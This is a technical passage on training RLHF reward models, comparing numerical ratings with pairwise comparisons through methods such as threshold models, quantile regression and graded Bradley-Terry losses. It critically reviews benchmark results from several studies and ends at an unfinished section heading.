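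Reinforcement learning normally needs one number per response, so developers have to combine the attribute scores. They can fix a weight for each attribute in advance, as in the HelpSteer2 "goodness" score. Fixed weights are simple and easy to inspect, but someone has to choose them. Nvidia's researchers tuned theirs on RewardBench, so that benchmark slightly overstates how well the combined score works.

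Fixed weights also treat every prompt alike. Suppose response A is rated 2 for correctness and 4 for coherence, and response B is rated 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence. If the prompt asks for the safe dose of a medicine, weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for coherence seem reasonable, and A scores 2.4 and B scores 3.6. If the prompt asks for a clearer version of a rambling paragraph, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 might be better, and A then ranks higher, with 3.2 to B's 2.8.

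ArmoRM, another reward model from 2024, learns such weights from data, as *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes. Developers first train the regression model on ratings to predict a score for each attribute, and then freeze it. They add a small gating network that reads the prompt and outputs a weight for each attribute. They train this network with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses, so comparisons determine how much each attribute counts. ArmoRM scored 90.8 on RewardBench with only 8 billion parameters, although its training data included many scores from language models as well as people.

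The simplest solution is to train on helpfulness alone. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares a model trained this way with one trained on all five attributes, both starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The helpfulness-only model scored higher on RewardBench overall (93.0 to 92.4) and in the Chat category (97.2 to 95.0), but lower in Chat-Hard (84.2 to 85.5).

A gap of 0.6 points on a benchmark of this size could be chance. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that predicting verbosity and complexity makes a reward model noticeably better at scoring helpfulness. The extra attributes may have added so little because correctness and helpfulness are almost perfectly correlated in HelpSteer2. These attributes are still useful for steering a model's style or finding out why a response scored badly.

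### Using only the order of the scores

Unlike squared error, the cumulative-threshold model, an older statistical method for ordered categories, doesn't assume equal steps. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out its most common form:

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\zeta_k - s)}}$$

The reward model gives each response a quality score $s$, which can be any number. The thresholds $\zeta_k$ divide the possible values of $s$ into regions, one for each point on the scale, and the training algorithm learns them along with the rest of the model. On a scale from 0 to 4 there are four thresholds. If they are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, a response with a quality of 1 gets these probabilities:

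| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 14% | 20% | 35% | 27% |

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the annotator's rating. It is 1.04 for a rating of 3 and about 3.05 for a rating of 0.

The loss uses only the order of the scale points, so relabelling them 0, 1, 5, 6 and 50 would not change it. The width of the gap between two neighbouring thresholds depends on how annotators use the point between them. The many-facet Rasch model, which corrects for annotator severity, also has thresholds, but it predicts the odds of each score against the one below it.

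Like the Rasch model, the cumulative-threshold model measures distances between rewards in log-odds, so its rewards are still not cardinal in the sense that developers need. It also cannot distinguish a divisive response from a mediocre one with the same $s$, because all responses share the same thresholds and $s$ alone therefore determines the probability of each rating.

Ranked return regression is a 2026 method tested on control tasks such as simulated locomotion. It ranks several attempts at a task by their predicted total reward and trains the reward model so that this ranking fits the ratings people gave. Those tests don't show how well it would work on text.

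### Predicting the spread of opinion

A reward model has to output more than one number per attribute to represent disagreement. Wang and colleagues did this with little computation for SteerLM 2.0, a newer version of their method for producing responses with chosen attribute scores. They rescaled each prediction to lie between 0 and 1, used it as the mean of a beta distribution (a flexible, bell-like curve on that interval), and calculated the probability of each rating from that distribution.

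Every curve has the same concentration, chosen to match the training data, so its spread depends only on the prediction. The standard deviation is 0.4 points for a prediction of 2 and about 0.29 for a prediction of 3.4. These curves can represent ordinary noise, but they cannot show that some annotators gave a 0 and others a 4. The method also fails if the linear layer predicts a score outside the scale.

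Quantile regression learns the spread from the data. The 0.9 quantile of a set of scores is the value that 90% of them fall at or below. To estimate it, the training algorithm uses a loss that treats guesses that are too low differently from guesses that are too high:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the rating, $q$ is the estimate and $\tau$ is the quantile. If half the ratings are 0 and half are 4, then for the 0.9 quantile an estimate of 2 has an average loss of 1.0 and an estimate of 4 has an average loss of 0.2. The best estimate for the 0.1 quantile is 0. If all the ratings are 2, the best estimate for both quantiles is 2. The quantile estimates therefore distinguish these two cases, while minimizing squared error gives an estimate of 2 in both.

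Dorka used this loss in a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had Bradley-Terry training. The reward model predicts 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes from eight datasets. Training took little compute because it updated only the new layers and left the language model frozen. A gating network like ArmoRM's then combines the attributes by taking a weighted average of their values at each quantile.

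The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, which uses similar data but predicts one number per attribute. The underlying Bradley-Terry model averages 84.7 over the same four categories. Dorka suspects that predicting quantiles works better when annotations conflict, but the 0.4-point lead over ArmoRM is too small to establish that.

The predicted spread also may not represent conflicting values. Five of the attributes come from the first HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per response. With one score per response, a model can learn only how scores vary among responses it treats as similar, and that variation reflects both differences of opinion and gaps in what the model has learned. Dorka lists training on several people's conflicting scores for the same response as future work.

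The way the model combines attributes also hides some conflicts between them. Suppose a response gets the worst score, 0, on every quantile of harmlessness and the best score, 1, on every quantile of helpfulness. If the two attributes have equal weights, every quantile of the combined score is 0.5, so the response looks uniformly average.

The spread of predicted rewards can still change what the policy learns. Dorka replaced the expected reward with the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets how heavily low rewards count. With $\lambda$ at 2, a response certain to get 0.5 scores −0.37, while one with equal chances of 0 and 1 scores −0.57. A policy trained this way had about the same expected reward as one trained on the expected reward, but higher predicted rewards at the five lowest quantiles. Dorka used the same reward model for training and evaluation,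 so people might not have found fewer bad responses.

### A probability for every score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces a reward model that outputs a probability for every score from 1 to 9. It prompts a language model to rate the response and uses the probabilities that the language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as the next word, without adding a new layer. The final reward is the average of the nine scores, weighted by their probabilities.

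Although its output looks like a rating, the basic version learns from pairs. Training maximises the probability that a score drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{s} P(A \text{ scores } s) \times P(B \text{ scores less than } s)$$

If A is equally likely to get a 5 or a 7, and B is equally likely to get a 4 or a 6, then a 7 for A is always higher than B's rating and a 5 is higher half the time, so A has a 75% chance of getting the higher rating.

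Pairs alone don't determine where on the scale a response belongs. The loss falls whenever the winner's score rises relative to the loser's, so training pushes winners towards 9 and losers towards 1, even when both responses are excellent. To correct this, the researchers added a coarse three-point rating scale of good (scores of 7–9), normal (4–6) and bad (1–3).

Simply confining each response to its own third of the scale meant that training no longer pushed a good response and a bad one further apart, because any score from 7 to 9 beats any score from 1 to 3. The final method therefore rewards a wider set of score combinations, so training pushes the two responses apart again while still concentrating the probabilities in the right region.

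In one test, the researchers trained models for role-play and measured how often they ranked pairs correctly and picked good or bad responses out of a group:

| Training method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Probabilities for scores 1–9 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| The same, with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

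Predicting a whole distribution did almost no better than a Bradley-Terry model with a margin based on the strength of the preference. The quality labels produced a clearer gain, although the test favours them somewhat because three of its four measures depend on the same good, normal and bad labels. On general benchmarks, switching from the Bradley-Terry loss to the new loss improved a 32-billion-parameter model by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

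The labels also improved calibration, which is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The average mismatch on RewardBench fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. The labels also moved scores towards the top of the scale for a set of 100 responses that experts considered good, and towards the bottom for a set of 100 that they considered bad.

The paper also shows how far reward-model benchmarks have moved since 2024. Its authors calculate one of their averages without RewardBench because of known contamination, which means that test material had leaked into training data. They also use PPE, which tests agreement with human preferences and the ability to recognise correct answers, and a broad benchmark called RMB:

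| | RewardBench | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 |
| Scores 1–9, 32B | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 |
| Scores 1–9 with quality labels, 32B | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

Skywork, a reward model trained on pairs, has the highest RewardBench score and the lowest score on every other test. Nemotron's 92.0 was a record in 2024, but a RewardBench score above 90 is now weak evidence that a reward model works well elsewhere. Most of the competing models are from 2024, so the table doesn't show how the new method compares with the best reward models of late 2026.

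### Three losses for graded comparisons

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores the grade in a graded comparison. Developers have modified it in three main ways, where $d$ is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other and $\sigma(d)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$:

$$\text{margin: } -\log \sigma(d-m) \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(d)$$

$$\text{soft label: } -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

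Touvron and colleagues used the margin loss for Llama 2. In one version, the margin $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The loss stays high until the difference in rewards exceeds the margin.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced the scaled loss, which multiplies the whole loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. This has the same effect as repeating strongly preferred pairs two or three times in the data, so the model learns more from them without requiring any particular difference in reward.

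The soft-label loss, which Apple used for its language models, converts each grade into a probability. Afsharrad and colleagues give the example of 0.95 for the strongest grade, then 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the weaker ones. Each probability corresponds to a target difference between the two responses' rewards, such as 2.9 for the strongest grade and 1.1 for "slightly better". If the difference is larger than the target, the loss reduces it.

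Suppose that the reward for A is 1 higher than the reward for B. Annotator 1 ticks "slightly better" and annotator 3 ticks "significantly better". The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart, measured by how fast the loss falls as the difference grows:

| | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| "Significantly better" | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

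The soft-label loss produces almost no gradient for annotator 1's judgment, because a difference of 1 is close to its target. The margin loss produces a larger gradient than the ordinary loss in both cases.

Touvron and colleagues found that the margin made their helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs of clearly different responses. But a larger margin also pushed rewards towards two extremes, and they warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change. Nvidia's researchers found no overall benefit from the margin. Their models scored 91.5 on RewardBench with either the ordinary loss or the margin, and 92.7 with the scaled loss.

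### Learning the thresholds from data

Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three losses depend on arbitrary numbers. Nothing in the data justifies giving "significantly better" a margin of 3 or three times the weight of "slightly better". This criticism is fair to the margin and scaled losses but a little unfair to soft labels, which have a probabilistic interpretation, even if developers still choose the probabilities by hand.

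Their alternative applies the cumulative-threshold model to the difference between two rewards. For a scale with three grades in each direction and a tie in the middle, the model learns six thresholds. Suppose they are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If the reward for A is 1 higher than the reward for B, the probabilities are:

| B much better | B better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A better | A much better |
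|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 11% | 20% | 24% | 26% | 12% |

Training adjusts both the rewards and the thresholds to reduce the loss on the grade that annotators chose. The thresholds in this example are symmetric around zero, which Afsharrad and colleagues proved is necessary if swapping the two responses reverses the grade. They also tested a version with six independent thresholds and an "all-threshold" loss, which adds a penalty for every threshold that the reward difference is on the wrong side of, so larger mistakes produce a larger loss.

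The researchers penalize the squared size of the thresholds because training can otherwise increase the rewards and thresholds forever. If the model already puts every training pair in the right region, doubling all the rewards and thresholds makes it more confident and lowers the loss. Without the penalty, both rewards and thresholds kept growing in their experiments.

They trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle errors and misleading style. Averaging the published accuracies over the six combinations of model and dataset gives:

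| Training method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Learned thresholds, independent | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3 | 60.7 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |

The symmetric version had the best average and came first in seven of the twelve comparisons. One of the three older losses came first in four, and the all-threshold loss came first in one. This lead is modest, and it is less reliable than it looks because each experiment used a single random seed.

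Two results suggest that luck could account for much of it. The symmetric and independent versions differ by only three adjustable numbers in a model with billions, yet their average RewardBench scores differ by 3.4 points. And when grades were deliberately corrupted, moving 75% of them one step up or down at random lowered the RewardBench score from 84.3 to 80.8, but moving all of them raised it to 84.6. More corruption shouldn't help, so differences of three or four points may be ordinary variation between runs.

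The shifts went up and down equally often, so they were not systematic and would largely cancel out. Afsharrad and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the thresholds absorb systematic errors. Thresholds could absorb a consistent shift, such as one from annotators who always exaggerate, but the experiment didn't test this. Replacing grades with random ones did more damage, lowering the RewardBench score to 80.4 with a quarter of the grades replaced, 75.7 with half, and 53.2, close to guessing, with all of them.

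The researchers also tested whether the model could predict the grade itself. On 448 HelpSteer2 pairs kept out of training, the symmetric version was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best results from models trained with the older losses, with thresholds fitted afterwards, were 16.1% and 48.7%. The researchers take this as proof that a model must learn its thresholds and rewards together.

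These comparison figures are surprisingly low. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 22% of pairs had an overall grade of zero and another 33% were one step away from it. A model that always predicted a tie would therefore be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time, which beats every model with thresholds fitted afterwards. The symmetric version learned something about preference strength, but it beats this trivial guess by much less than it beats the published alternatives.

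Afsharrad and colleagues also report less severe mistakes. When an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the two rewards differed by 3.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for the symmetric version. But the penalty on thresholds also keeps rewards small, and their theorem shows that without the penalty, the overall size of the rewards is arbitrary. A fair comparison would first divide each model's rewards by their standard deviation. The number of wrong rankings fell from 433 to 282, which is better evidence that the grades helped because it doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

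### Checking comparison-trained rewards against ratings

Touvron and colleagues tested whether rewards learned from comparisons can also work as absolute scores. They collected separate prompts for helpfulness and safety, and three annotators rated the quality of the responses on a seven-point scale. Rewards rose with the ratings, and the team concluded that the reward models could score individual responses even though they had learned only from pairs.

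If the arbitrary zero points of Bradley-Terry rewards had varied widely between prompts, the rewards would have had little relation to ratings collected across many prompts. The zero points may have stayed similar because the same network scores every prompt, so features that make an answer good on one prompt tend to raise the reward on others.

However, an average trend can exist alongside large errors on particular prompts, and it doesn't show that equal differences in reward match equal differences in rating.

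## Are ratings better or worse than comparisons?

Two ratings contain more detail than one comparison, but the detail helps only if annotators rate accurately enough. People may also judge faster in one format than the other, or apply different standards when rating than when comparing. Researchers have tested all of these effects, and their results don't consistently favour either format.

### Fewer errors or more detail?

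Ratings from people can be worse than comparisons, even though developers can convert ratings into comparisons but not the reverse. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) showed this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give every item a number or to pick the item with the higher number from each pair.

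The researchers then converted the numbers into choices, counted a tie as half an error, and compared the error rates. Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and the relevance of search results, had no correct answers, so their "error" is how often people disagreed with one another. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
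|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

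Shah and colleagues found that comparing was faster and more accurate than rating on every task. They concluded that people don't compare two things by privately scoring each one and checking which score is higher.

The results are weaker evidence against bounded rating scales than they seem. The gap was widest for distances between cities, where people had to come up with a figure from memory, which an annotator choosing among five described points doesn't have to do. The error rates differed by only two percentage points for judging taglines on originality, clarity and relevance, the task most like evaluating generated text.

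A comparison also gives less information than a pair of equally accurate ratings, because it records only which response the annotator thinks is better. Suppose a rating is the true quality of a response plus a random error, and annotators make the same errors when they compare two responses. If the responses are about equally good, it takes about 157 comparisons to estimate the difference between them as precisely as 100 pairs of ratings would. If the true difference is twice the standard deviation of the errors in that difference, it takes about 760, because nearly everyone picks the better response and the choices barely show how much better it is. For two close responses, a comparison gives more information than a pair of ratings only if comparing reduces the typical error by more than a fifth.

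Shah and colleagues proved a more general result. They considered the best possible method of estimating the quality of $d$ items from $n$ judgments, spread evenly, and asked how large its average squared error could be in the worst case:

$$\text{ratings: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

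Here $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_o$ are the standard deviations of the errors in ratings and comparisons. The number $\kappa$ is at most 0.25 and shrinks as the differences between items grow relative to the errors. Both formulas scale the same way with $d$ and $n$, so with enough data the choice of format depends on how noisy the judgments are.

The theorem gives little practical guidance beyond that, because the limits for comparisons are so far apart. Even when $\kappa$ is 0.25, the upper limit is 400,000 times the lower one. Comparisons are therefore guaranteed to be better only if their errors are less than about a ninth the size of those in ratings, and ratings only if their errors are less than about a seventieth the size of those in comparisons. The theorem also counts a comparison as one judgment, although the annotator has to read two responses.

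Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few ratings and a few comparisons on items with known answers and measuring the noise in each. Developers could do this for factual questions, but not for judgments of a poem's quality, which have no known answers.

### Three studies of the same texts in both formats

Results for circles and piano notes may not apply to text, so studies that collected both ratings and comparisons of the same texts are more relevant.

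In the student translation study, Kreutzer and colleagues translated sentences from German TED talks into English with a general translation system and with a version adapted to such talks. They chose 400 sentences whose two translations were similar in length but differed as much as possible in an automatic quality score. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations, and 14 others compared them in 400 pairs, with an option for no preference.

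*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the pairs and could call a tie. Four people judged each item. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also did both tasks on a much larger set of answers.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Nvidia had the same annotators rate and compare responses. They first rated the two responses to a prompt from 0 to 4 on each HelpSteer2 attribute, then said whether the first or the second was slightly better, better or much better. Nvidia recorded these six options as whole numbers from −3 to 3, leaving out 0. A seventh option let annotators reject both responses as invalid. The guidelines explained when to use each grade, much as they did for the ratings. "Slightly better"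 was for differences in clarity, formatting or taste, while "much better" applied if, for example, only one response was correct.

If a study has one group rate and another compare, the effect of the format is hard to separate from differences between the groups. If the same people rate and then compare, they are likely to remember their ratings and choose accordingly.

### Do annotators agree more when they compare?

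In the translation study, agreement between students, measured by alpha, was 0.239 for comparisons, 0.231 for raw ratings and 0.282 for standardised ratings. Students who compared translations repeated their own judgments more consistently than students who rated them (average alpha 0.509 against 0.401), but with only 30 students, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

Dropping all but the five most self-consistent students raised agreement to 0.506 on ratings but only to 0.391 on comparisons. Standardising ratings can correct for a strict rater, but comparisons have no equivalent correction.

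Nvidia's figures initially appear to favour comparisons. After the same kind of filtering, weighted kappa was 0.843 for comparisons and 0.791 for the HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings. The kappa for comparisons was 0.489 before filtering, and it reached 0.878 when the team also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average judgment rounded to zero.

But this filtering raises kappa by itself, and dropping the near-ties raises it further because annotators found the remaining pairs easier to separate. The figures from before any filtering are better to compare, and they were similar, at 0.489 for comparisons and 0.465 for the first helpfulness ratings. The lack of a 0 on the comparison scale also lowers its kappa slightly, because two annotators who think a pair is nearly tied but lean in opposite directions record −1 and 1, which counts as a difference of two points.

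### Do ratings and comparisons pick the same winner?

Bansal and colleagues converted their human ratings into preferences by checking which answer in each pair had the higher score, and set these against the direct comparisons. The table shows the share of the 500 pairs that fell into each combination, after the researchers had combined the judgments of three people in each format:

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
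|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: first answer** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: second answer** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats agree on 40.6% of pairs and disagree on 59.4%. (The paper gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but its own tables show that these two figures belong the other way round.)

Most of this disagreement comes from the 45% of pairs in which one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, and when both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. Many ties are likely because about 80% of the answers scored above 4 out of 7, and people gave a large share of them a 7.

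Bansal and colleagues describe the 59.4% as an inconsistency between formats, but ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of it. They tested how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side had called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring ratings against comparisons in the same way, using the table above, gives 63.1%. People using different formats therefore matched about as well as people using the same format.

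The format may still have an effect. The 63.1% comes from the combined judgments of three people on each side, which should be less noisy than one person's, so it should be higher than 62.7% if the format had no effect. GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons also disagreed on 58% of pairs, although they picked opposite winners in only 9%. In another test, the researchers compared ratings of answers shown side by side with ratings of answers shown alone. These also disagreed on 58% of pairs, even though both used the same scale.

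Annotators' explanations suggest one way the format could matter. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and neither answer followed them all. The annotators who compared the answers preferred the longer one by two to one, and one of them liked that it turned the task into a riddle and called the other "kind of boring". The annotators who rated the answers went through the rules and gave the longer one a 2 and the other a 4. Rating an answer by itself may encourage people to check it against the instructions, while seeing two together draws attention to their differences. The evidence for this is weak, since there are only a few such examples and different people did the rating and the comparing.

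Nvidia's annotators were far more consistent. The strength of their preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings, and for 93.4% of strong preferences the ratings differed by three or four points. Much of this consistency is probably because the same people rated and compared the responses in quick succession.

In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. Nvidia's researchers took this as evidence that comparisons reveal differences too small to show on a five-point scale. This is very likely true of some pairs, but chance can also produce a consistent preference. If three annotators with no opinion each tossed a coin between the two "slightly better" options, all three would choose the same response a quarter of the time. If five tossed coins and the team kept the three closest judgments,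 those three would always match.

The guidelines also required annotators to choose the shorter response when two were otherwise tied. Some of the consistent preferences may therefore come from that rule rather than from a difference in quality that annotators noticed.

### Which format trains the better reward model?

Kreutzer and colleagues trained a regression reward model on the standardised ratings and a Bradley-Terry model on the comparisons. Both were small neural networks that also learned from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, because 800 human judgments would not have been enough. The researchers then measured the correlation between the rewards and TER, a measure of how much editing a translation needs to match a human one. For a good reward model, this correlation should be strongly negative. It was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained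 on comparisons.

Reinforcement learning then raised the translation system's BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the comparisons model. The difference is small, but scores varied by less than 0.1 across three runs with each model.

The researchers attribute the success of ratings partly to their reliability, but one of their own experiments suggests a different explanation. They repeated the training with automatic quality scores in place of human judgments, which removed human error, and ratings still did better. BLEU rose to 28.2 with simulated ratings and 27.8 with simulated comparisons. The regression model may have done better simply because it learned from 800 scores, while the Bradley-Terry model learned from 400 pairs with no record of how far apart the translations were. The simulated comparisons also provided an unusually weak signal. If one translation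 scored 0.6 and the other 0.4, the formula gave the first only a 55% chance of winning.

At Nvidia, both kinds of reward model started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and learned from the same responses. Their RewardBench scores were:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry on comparisons | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, which gives strong preferences more weight | 92.7 |
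| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry on ratings converted into pairs | 92.9 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, then regression | 92.2 |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* concludes that the format hardly matters as long as the training method uses everything the annotators recorded. Comparisons did about as well as ratings once the loss accounted for the strength of each preference.

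Combining ratings and comparisons gave the best result. Training on ratings converted into comparisons after regression brought no improvement, which suggests that the gain came from new information in the comparisons and not just from a second round of training. Regression worked better as the first step, probably because a Bradley-Terry model's rewards can be far outside the 0-to-4 range that regression has to predict.

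The gaps of less than a point could be due to chance. The team saved several versions of each model and reported the one that scored highest on RewardBench, which favours versions that scored well by chance. The training prompts also overlapped slightly with the benchmark, and removing the overlap lowered the combined model's score from 93.7 to 93.3.

More recently, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reported a gain from adding coarse quality labels to comparisons, which also supports combining the formats. Nvidia, by contrast, started with ratings.

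The combined model's rewards don't follow the 0-to-4 scale, so developers can't use it to discard every response below a 3, as they can with Nvidia's regression model. The final version of the combined model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

### Each format wins its own test

Bansal and colleagues then tested how the feedback format affects a chatbot's answers. They trained one reward model on 24,600 ratings and another on 46,500 comparisons, nearly half of which were ties and had to be discarded. GPT-3.5 made all these judgments because human ones would have cost too much. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the best.

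People then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two directly or by rating each one separately. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

| Reward model trained on | Judged by comparisons | Judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | +5.3 | +5.0 |
| Comparisons | +11.2 | +4.3 |

Each model did better when evaluated in the format it was trained on. This is probably because a reward model trained on ratings learns to pick answers with the qualities that raise ratings, and evaluators who give ratings reward those same qualities. The same applies to comparisons.

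The human results support only half of this pattern. The comparisons model had a fairly large advantage when people compared answers, but the ratings model's lead of 0.7 points when people rated them is negligible, because a win rate measured on 553 prompts is uncertain by about four points either way.

The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge. In a version of the experiment with different reward models, the ratings model won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated answers, and the comparisons model won 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 compared them. This could be partly because GPT-3.5 was consistent with its own earlier judgments. The researchers also converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss. Each model still did better when evaluated in its own format, so the effect seems to come from the judgments and not from the difference between regression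 and Bradley-Terry training.

Nvidia's results contain a similar pattern, although the researchers did not present it this way. They used Direct Preference Optimization to train one policy on the comparisons and another on the helpfulness ratings converted into pairs:

| | MT Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Trained on converted ratings | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
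| Trained on comparisons | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |

A version of GPT-4 judged all three benchmarks, scoring answers from 1 to 10 on MT Bench and comparing them with another model's answers on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard. The two policies are almost level on MT Bench, but the one trained on comparisons is well ahead on the other two, perhaps because they also use comparisons. Another possible explanation is that converting ratings into pairs discards ties and the size of every difference, which puts ratings at a disadvantage.

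Nvidia's regression and Bradley-Terry models nearly tied on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. Bradley-Terry models are trained on similar comparisons, so regression might have done better than Bradley-Terry on a test of how accurately models rate individual responses.

Nvidia improved the combined reward model by moving its weights further in the direction the Bradley-Terry stage had moved them, and the new version scored 94.1 on RewardBench. Training with this version and the REINFORCE algorithm produced Nvidia's most successful policy, raising its score from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena Hard, from 38.1 to 57.6 on AlpacaEval and from 8.22 to 8.98 on MT Bench. With the same reward model and the more common algorithm PPO, the policy reached only 58.6 on Arena Hard. The choice of algorithm therefore made a much larger difference than any choice of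 format in these experiments.

The score of 85.0 was the highest on Arena Hard on 1 October 2024. It shows that a reward model built from both formats can train a strong policy. It doesn't show that both formats were necessary, because the team didn't run REINFORCE with a reward model trained on only one of them. The average answer also grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters, but the large gain on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, suggests that the longer answers were not just padding.

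### What each judgment costs

Comparing was quicker in all of Shah and colleagues' tasks, but most of their items were quick to take in. With a long chatbot answer, the annotator spends much of the time reading, and a comparison requires reading two answers. The students in the translation study found comparing only slightly easier than rating. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), those who compared translations gave their task 5.7 on average, and those who rated them gave theirs 4.8. Raters had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other, and students who compared had trouble when two translations were similar or equally bad.

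The number of judgments can affect the total cost more than the cost of each judgment does. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for GPT-3.5's ratings and $600 for its comparisons. Five answers to a prompt need five ratings, but they form ten pairs, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the answer that came first. Position may not explain why Nvidia's annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They gave the second response the higher rating about as often as they preferred it, so it may have been better more often.

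Developers don't have to compare every pair of responses. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that, for a fixed number of judgments, comparing every item with one reference item gives errors of the same order as spreading the judgments over all possible pairs. Ten responses could therefore need only nine pairings instead of 45. Comparing items in a chain, each with the next, is much worse because errors build up along the chain. In the worst case, the total squared error grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of items, rather than the square. Asking for the best of several items, as Ziegler and colleagues did with four texts, changes the size of the error but not how quickly it falls as judgments accumulate.

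All these results require a chain of comparisons that connects every item to every other. Ordinary preference data have no such chain between responses to different prompts, so Bradley-Terry rewards aren't necessarily comparable across prompts.

Annotators who have already read and rated two responses should need little extra work to say which is better. Nvidia's procedure is therefore an efficient way to collect both ratings and comparisons, although the comparisons are less independent of the ratings than if they were collected separately.

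### Why the studies reach different verdicts

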